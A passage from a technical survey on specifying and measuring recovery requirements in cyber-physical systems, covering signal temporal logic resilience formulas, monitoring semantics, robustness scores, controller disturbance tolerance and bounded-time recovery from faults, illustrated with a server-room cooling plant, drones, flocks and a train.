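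"Always R" tests every instant, including those at which there is nothing to recover from. Chen and colleagues instead say that it enforces the requirement for each recovery episode in the interval, where a recovery episode is a step at which the condition changes from false to true. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* repeats this reading when it describes the formula's score as that of the worst recovery episode. But in Chen and colleagues' own worked example, one of the three worst scores comes from an instant when the condition holds and has one step left. The conclusion that "always R" rules out repeated recovery comes from analyzing their definitions, and there seems to be no published discussion of it. It does not affect the controller in the later paper, which uses R only at the current moment.

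The problem is easy to overlook because bounded response does not have it. If the plant is in range now, F^[0,α] safe is already true, so G F^[0,α] safe means the same with or without the trigger. The same is true of R when β = 1, because it reduces to F^[0,α] safe, but a longer holding time makes the trigger necessary.

The fourth template, "always, if violated then R", expresses the intended requirement. On the ten-step trace, it is true at every time from 0 to 8. Checking R at every violating instant is no stricter than checking it once per excursion, because if R is true when the plant leaves range, it stays true until the plant returns. The formula needs no new operator in the language of Chen and colleagues, since "if not safe then R" means the same as "safe or R".

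Moving "always" inside R changes the requirement. When R(α, β) is applied to "always safe", the recovery time is how long the system takes to reach a point after which it never leaves the safe condition. The drone repeatedly came within 1.5 metres of a building as it spiralled upwards, and it reached such a point only after 77.3 seconds, missing its four-second deadline. Most of its individual returns to safety were much quicker.

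The same template works better for space than for time. In *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) require a system to reach a suitable location within one distance and then be able to continue through suitable locations for another. Their example is a solar-powered rover looking for places to recharge. A rover next to the edge of a sunny area can meet the second requirement by turning back into it. A plant that is about to leave its range has no such alternative, because its signal has only one continuation in time.

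### Different definitions of until

R also depends on the definition of the until operator, which varies between papers. Yu, Lee and Bae (2026), in *Unfolding Continuous Time*, follow what they call the standard semantics, which requires both sides of the until to be true at t′.

| Where the left side must be true | Used by | Effect on R |
|---|---|---|
| from t up to but not including t′ | Chen and colleagues | works as intended |
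| strictly between t and t′ | Maler and Ničković | can be true at the last safe instant before an excursion |
| from t up to and including t′ | Boufaied and colleagues; Yu and colleagues | never true |

Under the last definition, R can never be true because the plant would have to be both in and out of range at t′. An engineer who copied the formula into a tool with this definition would see every recovery fail. In discrete time, the following version works at any violating instant:

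¬safe U^[0,α−1] G^[1,β] safe

It picks out the last unsafe step instead of the first safe one, and requires the next β steps to be safe.

Maler and Ničković's definition does not depend on the value at t itself. On the ten-step trace with α raised to 4, R would then be true at time 2, because the plant is out of range at times 3, 4 and 5 and starts a two-step stay in range at time 6. If β is 2, "always R" would therefore accept repeated excursions that are each shorter than α. If β is 3 or more, it would reject them again, because R would be false two steps before the next excursion. The triggered version gives the same answer under both definitions.

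### When the recording ends too early

Determining whether R holds at a given time may require recording for another α + β, which is 40 minutes for the plant. The ten-step trace does not determine whether R holds at time 9. Adding readings at times 10 and 11 could be enough, and adding readings up to time 13 certainly would be.

Some definitions assign a truth value anyway. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) explains the usual convention. "Eventually" and "until" are strong operators, which fail unless the awaited event happens before the trace ends. "Always" is weak, so it fails only if the trace contains a violation. R combines the two types, which produces odd results. If the recording stops five minutes after the plant leaves its range, R is false, although the plant had five minutes left to return. If the recording stops one minute after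 a timely return, R is true, although 29 minutes of the holding time remain.

Chen and colleagues instead extend a short trace by repeating its last value, and they warn that this can overestimate recoverability or durability. If the ten-step trace had stopped at time 8, repeating "true" would make R true there, but the reading at time 9 shows that R is false there. Their numerical scores have the opposite problem, because they count only the time up to the end of the recording. The drone never exceeded its height limit, but the score of "always R" for that limit still indicates a missed holding time, because no time was left at the last instant.

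A third option is to allow the verdict "inconclusive". *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) calls a formula true if every possible continuation of the recording satisfies it, false if every continuation violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. Its monitor therefore never reports a violation before the response is due. For the plant, R would become false as soon as the deadline passed without a return or the first return ended too soon, and true once the plant had stayed in range for 30 minutes. A requirement that applies "always" cannot become true while the plant is running, because the next excursion might violate it.

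This suits a plant in operation. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues more generally that a monitor observes the beginning of a longer behaviour, so rules made for completed finite traces are unsuitable. But an auditor with an old log may never get the missing readings, and should report the undecided excursions separately from the passes and failures.

### Continuous time

A temperature changes continuously, and continuous time has no next instant. Chen and colleagues leave continuous time for later work but expect the extension to be straightforward. The argument about "always R" carries over and holds there for every β above zero. If the condition is true at t and fails within time β after t, R is false at t.

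R needs more care because its until operator requires a first safe instant. If "safe" means at most 27 °C, a cooling plant is first safe when it reaches 27 °C, but if it means strictly below 27 °C, there is no first safe instant, because every safe moment follows an earlier one. R would then be false throughout every excursion, however good the recovery. Treating the signal as constant between readings solves this for threshold predicates, because each new value starts at a definite time. This may not work when the condition to regain is itself a temporal formula. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) notes that a formula's truth value can change immediately after an instant, even when the input signals cannot.

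Triggers have a similar problem. Maler and Ničković provide operators for the moments when a condition becomes true or false. When the temperature rises smoothly through 27 °C, "safe" is still true at the moment of crossing and false immediately afterwards. Under Chen and colleagues' until, R is false at that moment, so if a requirement tested R only then, it would fail for every excursion. Using ¬safe as the trigger avoids this.

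### Excursions between readings

A monitoring tool can interpret the same readings in two ways. *RTAMT* (2025), which describes one such tool, explains that a discrete-time interpretation numbers equally spaced samples, while a dense-time interpretation allows the signal to change at any moment. According to *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the two agree if the signal does not change between ticks. In its example, a second heart signal must exceed a threshold between 180 and 240 milliseconds after the first. With a tick every millisecond, the check covers 61 ticks instead of every point in the interval.

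The plant does not meet that condition, because its temperature changes between readings. The more general results in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) help little here, because the main theorems cover only formulas without nested temporal operators, and R has an "always" inside an "until".

For triggered R, though, the only possible error is a false pass, provided that the readings are accurate and equally spaced and that α and β are whole numbers of reading intervals. Suppose every real excursion lasts at most ten minutes and is followed by at least 30 safe minutes. One-minute readings then include at most ten unsafe readings in a row, followed by at least 30 safe ones, so a plant that meets the requirement always passes.

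A pass is less reliable. An excursion of 10.9 minutes may contain only ten readings, so the recovery can appear to be on time. When a brief excursion falls between two readings, two short stays can look like one long stay. The readings can also miss a brief first return, so the monitor treats the second return as the first.

Maler and Ničković recommend safety margins for such cases. The owner could test for a deadline of nine minutes and a holding time of 31, which covers the error of up to one minute in each measured duration. This test still misses excursions that fall entirely between readings. To catch those, the owner needs a limit on how fast the temperature can change. If it can change by at most 0.5 °C a minute, two readings of at most 26.75 °C taken one minute apart guarantee that it did not exceed 27 °C between them. With the formula's threshold lowered to 26.75 °C, the monitor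 would therefore catch every real excursion but also count some harmless ones.

Another remedy, available in many simulators, is to take smaller steps around a threshold to locate each crossing accurately. When the simulator is not accessible, Maler and Ničković draw a straight line between consecutive readings on opposite sides of the threshold and take the point where the line meets the threshold as the crossing time. This gives better estimates of when an excursion began and ended, but it misses any excursion that starts and ends between two safe readings.

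## Measuring by how much a recovery requirement is met or missed

The resilience formula R(α, β) is false both for a cooling plant that returned to range one minute late and for one that never returned. Engineers who compare controllers, or who want a warning before a requirement fails, need to measure by how much the requirement is met or missed. STL already had two such measures, robustness in value and robustness in time, but neither shows whether a recovery took too long or did not last long enough.

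### Robustness in value and in time

Robustness in value starts from the distance to the threshold. With the plant's limit of 27 °C, a reading of 26 °C scores 1 and a reading of 28 °C scores −1. The score of a longer formula follows from its parts:

- ¬φ has the score of φ with the opposite sign.
- φ ∧ ψ has the lower of the two scores.
- F has the highest score in its interval, and G has the lowest.
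- For φ U ψ, a program takes each permitted time t′ and finds the lower of two numbers, the score of ψ at t′ and the lowest score of φ before t′. The highest result over all t′ is the score of the formula.

The formula is true if its score is positive and false if its score is negative. With a score of −1, the formula would stay false if each reading changed by less than 1 °C.

Two recordings of the plant have a reading every minute, with α = 10 and β = 30. The temperature is 28 °C whenever the plant is out of range and 26 °C whenever it is in range. In the first recording, the plant returns to range after 13 minutes and stays there for an hour. In the second, it returns after 2 minutes, stays for 27, leaves for 3, and then returns permanently.

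| | Late return | Early relapse |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes until the first return | 13 | 2 |
| Minutes in range after it | 60 | 27 |
| Robustness of R in value | −1 | −1 |
| Robustness of R in time | −2 | −2 |
| Pair score | (−3, 30) | (8, −3) |

Both recordings have a value score of −1 because readings 1 °C above the limit make each one fail R. A plant that stayed at 28 °C forever would also score −1.

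Another drawback of the value score is that a worse excursion can raise it when R is true. The left side of the until requires the plant to be out of range before it returns, so a slight excursion limits the score. A plant that reads 27.2 °C once and then stays at 25 °C scores 0.2. If the first reading is 30 °C instead, the score rises to 2.

Robustness in time measures how long a condition keeps its present truth value. If "safe" is true now and at every reading for the next d minutes, it scores d, and if it is false throughout that time, it scores −d. Longer formulas follow the same rules as before. The late return scores −2 because the plant is still out of range at minute 10, the last moment allowed for a return, and at the next two readings. The early relapse also scores −2, but that score measures the length of the second excursion, from the reading at minute 29 to the one at minute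 31, rather than how late the plant returned.

Chen and colleagues point out a further problem with readings at fixed intervals. A plant has a time score of 0 whether it is in range now and out at the next reading, or out now and back in range at the next reading.

### The pair score

Chen and colleagues replace the single number with a pair:

(α − recovery time, time held − β)

The recovery time runs from the moment of evaluation to the first safe reading, and is zero if the plant is already in range. The time held runs from that reading to the next unsafe one. The late return scores (−3, 30) because the plant recovered three minutes late and then stayed in range 30 minutes longer than required. The early relapse scores (8, −3) because the plant recovered eight minutes early but stayed in range three minutes less than required.

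If the condition never returns, the recovery time is the rest of the recording and the time held is zero. For a single R, the formula is true exactly when neither number is negative, provided the recording is long enough.

Comparing two pairs is harder. The usual method is Pareto comparison, in which one pair beats another if it is at least as good in both numbers and better in one. This rule ranks neither (−2, 3) nor (1, 1) above the other, but the system that scored (1, 1) should rank higher because it met both requirements, while the one that scored (−2, 3) missed its deadline.

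Chen and colleagues therefore compare signs first. Each positive number counts as 1, each negative number as −1 and zero as 0, and the pair with the higher sum ranks higher. They use Pareto comparison only when the sums are equal. The sum is 0 for (−2, 3) and 2 for (1, 1), so (1, 1) ranks higher.

The late return and the early relapse both have a sum of 0, and neither beats the other by Pareto comparison, so they tie. The tie is deliberate, because the order gives neither speed nor duration priority. An owner choosing between the two plants must still decide which failure does more harm.

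The treatment of zero is harder to justify. A plant that returns exactly at the deadline and then holds for 500 minutes longer than required scores (0, 500), and the signs of these two values sum to 1. It ranks below a plant that scores (1, 1), whose signs sum to 2, although both plants satisfy R and few owners would prefer the second.

### Why some formulas have several pairs

When a formula combines several recovery requirements, Chen and colleagues keep the best pairs for "or" and "eventually" and the worst pairs for "and" and "always". Negation reverses the sign of both values in each pair.

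Pairs can tie, so there may be several best or worst ones. If one recovery scores (2, 5) and another (3, 3), the first lasted longer but the second was quicker, so the score of "one or the other" is the set of both pairs. Tied pairs are not always interchangeable. For example, (−1, 2) ties with both (1, −2) and (2, −1), although (2, −1) is better than (1, −2).

In one of their examples, a signal should be above zero, with α = 1 step and β = 2 steps. The score of "always R" over times 0 to 20 is the set {(−1, 2), (1, −1), (−2, 3)}. The pairs (−1, 2) and (−2, 3) describe late recoveries of different lengths, while (1, −1) comes from the trigger problem with "always R".

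### What the score proves

Chen and colleagues prove a soundness and completeness theorem that connects these sets to the truth of the formula. If a pair in the set beats (0, 0), the formula is true, and if (0, 0) beats a pair in the set, the formula is false. Conversely, a true formula always has a pair that beats or ties with (0, 0), and a false one always has a pair that loses to or ties with (0, 0).

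The theorem does not determine whether R is true when one number is positive and the other negative, because the pair then ties with (0, 0). For example, if a plant returns two minutes early but holds for one minute less than required, its pair is (2, −1) and R is false. The same is true of the late return and the early relapse. The theorem therefore excludes the cases the pair was designed to show, in which a system meets one requirement and misses the other.

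For a single R, it is enough to check that neither number is negative, but this does not work for compound formulas. R is false for a plant with the pair (2, −1). R is also false for a plant with the pair (−2, 1), so "not R" is true for that plant, and its score is (2, −1). The same score can therefore belong to a true formula or a false one, so the score alone does not always determine whether a formula is true.

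This affects triggered R, which is the same as "safe or R". In the language of Chen and colleagues, "safe" alone must be written as R(0, 1). At the last safe reading before an excursion, R(0, 1) scores (0, 0), because the condition already holds and lasts exactly one more step. The whole requirement then ties with zero even if the plant recovers perfectly from every excursion. An analyst can avoid this by calculating one pair at the start of each excursion and checking the signs.

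### A delivery drone

Chen and colleagues tested the score on a simulated four-rotor drone that carries packages to the roofs of two neighbouring buildings. The load makes it spiral on the way up. There are four requirements:

- The drone stays at or below 120 metres.
- It hovers within a metre of the first delivery point for one second, starting within 43 seconds.
- It hovers within a metre of the second delivery point for three seconds, starting within 65 seconds.
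- It stays at least 1.5 metres from the buildings.

They set α and β to 4 seconds so that repeated violations and recoveries would show up. They then scored each requirement twice, once with "always" and "eventually" inside R and once with them outside it.

| Requirement | Operators inside R | Operators outside R |
|---|---|---|
| Height | (4, 126) | (4, −4) |
| First delivery | (0.1, 45.5) | (3.95, −3.5), (4, −3.55) |
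| Second delivery | (−0.2, 65.05) | (−0.2, 3.05) |
| Distance from buildings | (−73.3, 48.7) | (−0.25, 5.8), (4, −4) |

The drone never broke the height limit. With "always" inside R, the recovery time is zero and the condition holds for all 130 seconds, which gives (4, 126). Moving "always" outside R gives (4, −4), where the second value is negative only because the recording ends.

For the deliveries, the left column measures lateness. The second delivery requirement is false at time 0 and becomes true at 4.2 seconds, because the three-second hover began 4.2 seconds after the 65-second limit. Recovery therefore takes 0.2 seconds longer than the four-second deadline α. For the same delivery, the published table lists only the pair (−0.2, 3.05) in the right column, but the text also gives (3.95, −1.35) and (4, −1.4).

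The distance requirement has the most informative score. The pair (−0.25, 5.8) comes from 8.4 seconds into the flight, when the drone took 4.25 seconds to return to a safe distance and then stayed there for 9.8 seconds. This was its slowest return, since the set would include any slower one. The pair (4, −4) again comes from the end of the recording. Ending the check a few seconds earlier would not solve the problem, because the last safe reading before each unsafe period would still score (4, −3.95).

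### A flock of 30 agents

The second study simulates 30 agents flocking in a plane. Each agent avoids crowding its neighbours, moves towards their average position and matches their heading. The run lasts 500 seconds, with ten steps a second. Random displacements of up to 20 metres in any direction disturb 20 of the agents from 100 to 150 seconds, from 250 to 300 and from 400 to 450.

Chen and colleagues check whether a flock has formed and whether it is connected. It has formed when a cost that combines spread and crowding is at most 500, and it is connected when links shorter than 25 metres join all the agents into one group. At every moment, each condition should hold within the next 60 seconds. Both α and β are 30 seconds.

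With the operators inside R, formation has the score pair (−239.4, 200.6) and connection has (−239.3, 200.7). With the operators outside R, connection has two pairs, (−42.7, 17.2) and (30, −30), and formation has four, (−42.1, 17.8), (−19, 13.4), (−21.8, 15.3) and (30, −30). For both formation and connection, (30, −30) comes from the last instant of the run.

The pair (−42.7, 17.2) is for time 130.2 seconds. From then, the flock took 72.7 seconds to reconnect and stayed connected for 47.2 seconds. It may have been disconnected for longer than 72.7 seconds in total, because the first disturbance began at 100 seconds and "eventually" selects the most favourable moments within each minute. The connection lasted until about 250.1 seconds, just after the second disturbance began. The 17.2 therefore depends mainly on when the experimenters scheduled that disturbance, and is a poor measure of how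 long the flock could have stayed together.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the flock is resilient to repeated random disturbances, although it reconnected far too late to meet their 30-second deadline.

### Computing the score

The calculations ran in MATLAB on a six-core laptop processor. Computing each drone score took 8.5 to 26.7 seconds. The flock scores took about 40 seconds with the operators inside R and 280 to 292 seconds with them outside. Longer time intervals slow the calculation because they require more evaluations and can produce larger sets of pairs.

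The worst-case running time grows as m·n^(2l+1) + n^(4L), where n is the number of steps in the recording, m is the number of R expressions, and l and L are the largest numbers of nested untils inside and outside R. For the drone's 2,600 steps and a single until outside R, the n^(4L) term is about 5 × 10^13, so the measured times are far below the worst case. A single R expression about a threshold takes much less time to evaluate. A program can work backwards through the recording once, updating the recovery time and the time held at each step, so its running time grows in proportion to n.

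### The largest disturbance a system can take

All the scores so far describe a recording of what happened and do not show how close the system came to behaving differently. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (Saoud, Jagtap and Soudjani, 2024) considers systems that move in discrete steps from a given starting state, with a disturbance of size at most ε at every step. It defines resilience as the largest ε for which the system satisfies its formula under every sequence of such disturbances. If the formula is false even without a disturbance, the resilience is zero, so a near miss and a complete failure score the same. The paper also mentions a signed version that separates the two.

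A disturbance acts on the system while it is running, and its effects can accumulate or die away. Robustness in value instead considers a finished recording shifted up or down by a fixed amount.

Two invented controllers for the cooling plant show the difference. Both start at 30 °C. The near-limit controller has a target of 26.8 °C and removes 80% of the remaining gap between the actual temperature and its target every minute. The low-target controller has a target of 24 °C but removes only 15% of the gap every minute. Without a disturbance, the near-limit controller is back in range after two minutes and the low-target controller after five. Over one hour, their pair scores for R(10, 30) are (8, 28) and (5, 25), so the near-limit controller scores better on both.

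Now suppose that extra heat from the servers adds 0.1 °C every minute. The near-limit controller settles 0.125 °C above its target and the low-target controller settles 0.67 °C above. But the near-limit controller's target is only 0.2 °C below the 27 °C limit, so it can tolerate at most 0.16 °C per minute. With any more steady heating, the temperature would never fall to 27 °C. The low-target controller can tolerate 0.34 °C per minute before it misses the ten-minute deadline. By this measure it is about twice as resilient, although it recovers more slowly.

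Saoud and colleagues apply their measure to a ring of nine rooms that start between 24 and 25 °C. Every room must be between 21 and 22 °C after exactly three steps, and must stay between 20.5 and 25 °C until then. The requirement holds if the outside temperature stays within 2.23 °C of its assumed value. In a second scenario, with a hotter start and a longer sequence of targets, the tolerance is 3.12 °C.

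The resilience of "φ and ψ" is the lower of the resilience values of φ and ψ. For "φ or ψ", it is at least the higher value and can exceed it, because the system may satisfy φ under some disturbances and ψ under others. In one example, the undisturbed system lands on the border between two target areas. It tolerates no disturbance if it must reach one particular area, but tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5 if it can reach either. The same applies to recovery deadlines, because "within ten minutes" means "at minute 0, or at minute 1", and so on up to minute 10. The highest resilience for any fixed minute is therefore only a lower bound on the resilience of the whole requirement.

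### Extensions to controllers and continuous time

The controller affects how large a disturbance the system can tolerate. In *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025) search for the controller settings and the largest tolerated disturbance together. For linear systems with linear controllers and suitable requirements, they reduce this search to an exact optimization problem. In one example, a mobile robot that had to be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6 could tolerate a disturbance of 0.0686 per step.

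For nonlinear systems, Ait Si and colleagues use randomly sampled disturbances, so the result is only probably correct. A cruise controller had to bring a car to a set distance and speed at step 3 and to a different distance and speed at step 4. With 10 samples, the tolerated disturbance was 0.039, but they could guarantee with 99% confidence only that a new disturbance would cause a failure less than 85% of the time. With 500 samples, the tolerance fell to 0.0305 and the bound on the failure probability to 4.6%, so the lower tolerance is more trustworthy. With 100 samples, a more flexible controller did better than the linear one, although the paper gives the flexible controller's tolerance as 0.078 in the text and 0.045 in a figure caption.

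*Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Monir, Ait Si and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to networks by treating the influence of neighbouring subsystems as a disturbance.

Das, Monir and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, adapt the measure to signal temporal logic. They calculate an envelope around the undisturbed path and look for the largest disturbance at which the formula still holds inside it, which gives a lower bound on the resilience. In one example, which is close to a recovery requirement, a system must reach a small target region within 7 seconds and stay there for 5 seconds while avoiding a forbidden region. The tolerated disturbance is 0.0396.

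In another example, a self-driving car must keep at least 3 metres from a fire truck at a crossing. The calculated tolerance is a speed error of 2.09 metres per second, and in simulation an error of 3 metres per second caused a collision. The calculated tolerance depends heavily on how tight the envelope is. For a motor that had to stay within safe limits, a cruder envelope reduced the tolerance from 0.2089 to about 2 × 10^(−10).

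The lower bound is less certain for recovery than for "always safe". Das and colleagues check the formula along a family of curves that together fill the envelope. If every curve avoids a danger zone, so does every path inside the envelope. But a disturbance that varies over time can move the system from one curve to another, and their proof does not rule out a path that misses a target every curve reaches at some moment.

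### The extra energy needed

A system may withstand a disturbance only by using a lot of control energy. *Energetic Resilience under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Das, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) measures this energy as the sum of the squared control inputs. Energetic resilience is the least energy needed to satisfy the formula under the worst disturbance of a given size, minus the least needed without a disturbance. A higher number is therefore worse, contrary to what the name suggests.

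In a fighter-jet model, an adversarial input of up to 0.1 acts on the roll, pitch and yaw rates. Keeping these rates within limits for six steps requires 1.787 units of extra energy, whereas bringing them within the same limits at exactly step 5 requires only 0.048. The controller has to correct every deviation to stay within the limits, but it can ignore earlier deviations if it only has to meet them at a fixed time. R requires the system both to arrive and to stay, so the holding time may well account for most of the extra energy it needs.

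The same idea applies to the two cooling controllers, although their rules are fixed and do not minimise energy. The effort is the sum of the squared cooling rates, in °C per minute, over the 40 minutes of α and β.

| | Near-limit controller | Low-target controller |
|---|---|---|
| Pair score for R(10, 30) over one hour | (8, 28) | (5, 25) |
| Largest tolerated disturbance, °C per minute | 0.16 | 0.34 |
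| Effort without a disturbance | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Extra effort at 0.1 °C per minute | 0.49 | 0.85 |

The near-limit controller is better on the pair score and extra effort, but worse on the tolerated disturbance. It also uses about twice as much total effort as the low-target controller at 0.1 °C per minute, a difference that extra effort alone does not show. An owner who expects steady conditions and wants short excursions would choose the near-limit controller, while one who expects sudden heavy loads would choose the low-target controller.

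### Distance instead of time

Some systems recover by moving somewhere else. If one server room overheats, for example, an operator might transfer the computing jobs to a cooler room. The distance to that room could matter more than the time the first room takes to cool down. Measured by distance, a data centre with a slow cooling plant and a cool room next door can do better than one with a fast plant whose nearest cool room is in another city.

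In their work on spatial resilience, Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of pair and the same sign-based order to distances. Their solar-powered rover must reach a charging place within 9 km and then be able to travel at least 12 km through such places. One route reaches a charging place after 7 km and then allows 17 km of such travel, which scores (2, 5). Another takes 8 km and then allows 27 km, which scores (1, 15). Because the rover can choose its route, even a single recovery requirement can have several best pairs.

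Zhang and colleagues do not allow a route to use the same road twice. Otherwise a rover could drive back and forth between two sunny places forever and score an infinite distance. They also check whether every place within 5 km of the start meets the requirement. The result, (9, −12), comes from a place where the rover can recharge immediately but that has no road leading directly to another charging place.

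## Choosing the deadline and the holding time

The methods described so far take α and β as given. A program can prove that the cooling plant returns to range within ten minutes as often as required, but that doesn't protect servers that overheat after eight. The owner has to derive both numbers from the physics of the room and the equipment in it.

### From time to damage to a deadline

Suppose heat starts to damage the servers at 35 °C. The plant's limit is 27 °C, but its sensors may read up to half a degree too low, so the air may already be at 27.5 °C when the readings pass the limit. Without cooling, the temperature rises by 0.5 °C a minute and takes 15 minutes to climb the remaining 7.5 °C.

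The deadline must be shorter than 15 minutes, because the owner needs time to act if the plant misses it. In this example, the owner would shut down the servers. Detection takes up to two minutes, since the sensors report once a minute and the alarm waits for a second high reading. The monitor therefore starts its clock late and notices a missed deadline equally late. The equipment also lags, because the servers go on heating the room for up to three minutes after the order to shut down. This leaves

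α = (35 − 27.5)/0.5 − 2 − 3 = 10 minutes

If every excursion were certain to end by the deadline, α could be almost 15 minutes. The five minutes protect the servers when the plant misses the deadline, which happens in 11% of excursions in the Markov model.

The result depends heavily on the rate of rise. The last column uses the original plant's rates and assumes that they stay the same.

| Rise per minute | Time to reach 35 °C | α | Probability of returning by α |
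|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 °C | 30 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.948 |
| 0.5 °C | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 0.888 |
| 0.75 °C | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.818 |
| 1 °C | 7.5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.657 |
| 1.5 °C | 5 minutes | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 °C a minute halves the time to damage but cuts α to a quarter of its value, because the five minutes of delay stay the same. If the owner kept the ten-minute deadline at the doubled rate, the room could reach 42.5 °C before the servers stopped heating it, even though the proof that the plant meets its deadline would still be correct.

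The rate of rise is the heat that the plant fails to remove per unit time, divided by the heat capacity of the room and its contents. If the owner measures this rate at half load and later runs the servers at full load, the deadline will be too long. A safe deadline is based on the fastest rise that can realistically occur.

The owner can also gain time by changing the equipment. If the temperature rises by 1 °C a minute, halving both delays raises α from 2.5 to 5 minutes. Lowering the limit from 27 to 25 °C raises α to 4.5 minutes, but the plant would then leave its range more often.

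### How long the recovery should last

The calculation of α assumes that each excursion starts with the full 7.5 °C of margin. An excursion that starts soon after another may have less, because the racks and walls stay warm after the air has cooled. The holding time should be long enough for them to cool too.

Suppose a bad excursion leaves the racks 7.5 °C warmer than usual, and the difference shrinks by 63% every ten minutes. As a cautious estimate, the owner can subtract the remaining difference from the margin for the next excursion. After ten minutes, 2.8 °C remains, which shortens the next deadline by five and a half minutes. After 30 minutes, 0.4 °C remains, which shortens it by about 45 seconds. A β of 30 minutes is therefore reasonable, with α reduced slightly to allow for the remaining 0.4 °C.

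With a much longer β, the result would depend mostly on whether a new disturbance happened to arrive during the holding time. Because of new disturbances, only 55% of recoveries last 30 minutes, and only 9% would last two hours. An owner who needs a long holding time has to reduce the disturbances, since improving the recovery can't prevent new ones.

### Bounded-time recovery

Control systems often consist of many small computers, and the same reasoning applies when one of them fails. *Fault Tolerance and the Five-Second Rule* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2015) proposes bounded-time recovery, which allows a system to produce wrong outputs for at most R seconds after a fault. More exactly, the outputs must be correct throughout any interval from t₁ to t₂ if no computer becomes faulty between t₁ − R and t₂. The definition covers Byzantine faults, in which a computer may do anything, for example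 because an attacker controls it.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues argue that many machines can tolerate R seconds of arbitrary behavior because inertia or thermal capacity limits how fast their physical state can change. An aircraft can fly safely over a fairly wide range of speeds and attitudes, and a short malfunction will not push it outside that range. In the cooling plant, 30 seconds of wrong commands would warm the room by at most 0.25 °C. R limits how long the commands are wrong, while α limits how long the temperature is out of range, so if R is short, the temperature may never go out of range at all.

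The main benefit is needing fewer copies of each task. The usual defence against Byzantine faults runs enough copies to hide the faults completely. *GeoShield* (Cai and Phan, 2025) explains that, on an unreliable network, this takes 3f + 1 copies to withstand f faulty computers, whereas detecting the faults takes only f + 1. For a single fault, detection needs two copies instead of four.

Detection uses up part of R, just as it uses up part of the plant's 15 minutes. *Bounded-time recovery for distributed real-time systems* (Gandhi, Roth and colleagues, 2020) considers computers that stop working. Every computer sends out a rising counter at regular intervals, and the others conclude that it has failed when its counter falls more than K rounds behind. Detection then takes at most K + 1 rounds, where K must exceed the number of links between the two most distant computers. In the tests, a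 round lasted 5 milliseconds and R was 100 milliseconds. If the most distant computers were four links apart, K could be 5, so detection would take up to 30 milliseconds and leave at least 70 for moving tasks to other machines. That is too short to work out a new schedule, so the system prepares one in advance for each combination of failures.

The tolerable outage varies widely. Gandhi and colleagues describe tens or hundreds of microseconds as common, while Cai and Phan give 500 milliseconds for building control and 2 seconds for the emergency disconnection of customers when a power grid's frequency drops. Samii and Rajkumar note that even within one modern car, each software task can have its own recovery time requirement.

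### A car and a train

The project page *BTR for CPS* reports a simulated attack on a slightly modified version of the computer network in a Volvo XC90. Cruise control was supposed to hold the car at 65 miles per hour. With REBOUND, a recovery system for Byzantine faults, the car misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds. Full braking for 50 milliseconds would have slowed the car by only about 1 mile per hour.

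Cai and Phan simulated a railway attack in more detail. A train travels at 90 metres per second towards an obstacle at the 10 km mark. An attacker in the control centre changes the limit of the train's permission to proceed from 10 km to 20 km. The false order arrives when the train is at 3.16 km, just as it should start to brake. The train's computers are due to receive a proof of correctness with the next regular message, and they report a fault when none arrives. A corrected order reaches the train 0.98 seconds after the false one.

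The time to damage depends on the emergency brake, which slows the train by 1.2 metres per second every second. Stopping therefore takes 3.375 km, so braking must start by the 6.625 km mark. The train would reach that point 38.5 seconds after the false order. Without the protection, the driver sees the obstacle from 3 km away and brakes at once, but the train still hits it at about 30 metres per second.

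The corrected order therefore comes more than 37 seconds before the last chance to stop. But the normal brake is half as strong, and the train was due to stop only 90 metres short of the obstacle. The delay uses up 87 of those metres, so the train has to brake hard for a short time before returning to the normal brake. A deadline based on passengers' comfort would be much shorter than one based on avoiding a crash.

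### Repeated faults

If each recovery can take up to R seconds, an attacker who controls f computers could keep the outputs wrong for f × R seconds in a row by starting a new fault on another computer just as the system recovers from the last. Chen, Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend R = D/f, where D is the longest outage the system can survive. If D is 600 milliseconds and three computers could be compromised, each recovery must take at most 200 milliseconds.

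Cai and Phan instead allow recovery from a single fault to take the whole of D, and guarantee recovery from F successive faults within F × D. With two faults, the outage could last twice as long as the system can tolerate, so an operator who fears repeated attacks should use the stricter rule. A holding time would make the division by f unnecessary, because the machine would regain its full margin between faults, but no system can guarantee a holding time when an attacker decides when the next fault begins.

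Inertia also gives little protection when something fragile is close by. *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to groups of robots that regularly check one another's records. A robot that doesn't get enough recent approvals goes into a safe mode, which might cut off its motors. In the tests, robots requested these checks every four seconds. Some warehouse robots move at 8 metres per second, so one could travel 32 metres between checks. Gandhi, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could do lasting damage before it is stopped, for example by crashing into another, and suggest keeping more distance between robots. The extra distance lengthens the time to damage, as a larger heat capacity would in the cooling plant.

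### What the pair allows over time

Together, α and β limit the share of time that a plant can spend out of range in the long run. Suppose a plant has n excursions, each lasting at most α and followed by at least β in range. It is then out of range for at most n·α and in range for at least n·β, so

fraction of time out of range ≤ α/(α + β)

For the plant, this bound is 10/40, or six hours a day. The plant in the earlier example, which alternates ten minutes out and 30 minutes in, reaches it exactly.

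Over short periods, the fraction can be higher. An hour can contain ten minutes out of range, 30 in range, ten out and ten in, which is 20 minutes out, or a third of the hour.

Lengthening β is a poor way to reduce the total time out of range. To keep the fraction of time out of range below p, β must be at least α(1/p − 1). For 5%, that is 190 minutes, and the plant would stay in range that long after only about 2% of its recoveries. The requirement would also reject a plant that leaves its range for one minute every three hours, even though it is out of range less than 1% of the time.

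### Limits on total time and severity

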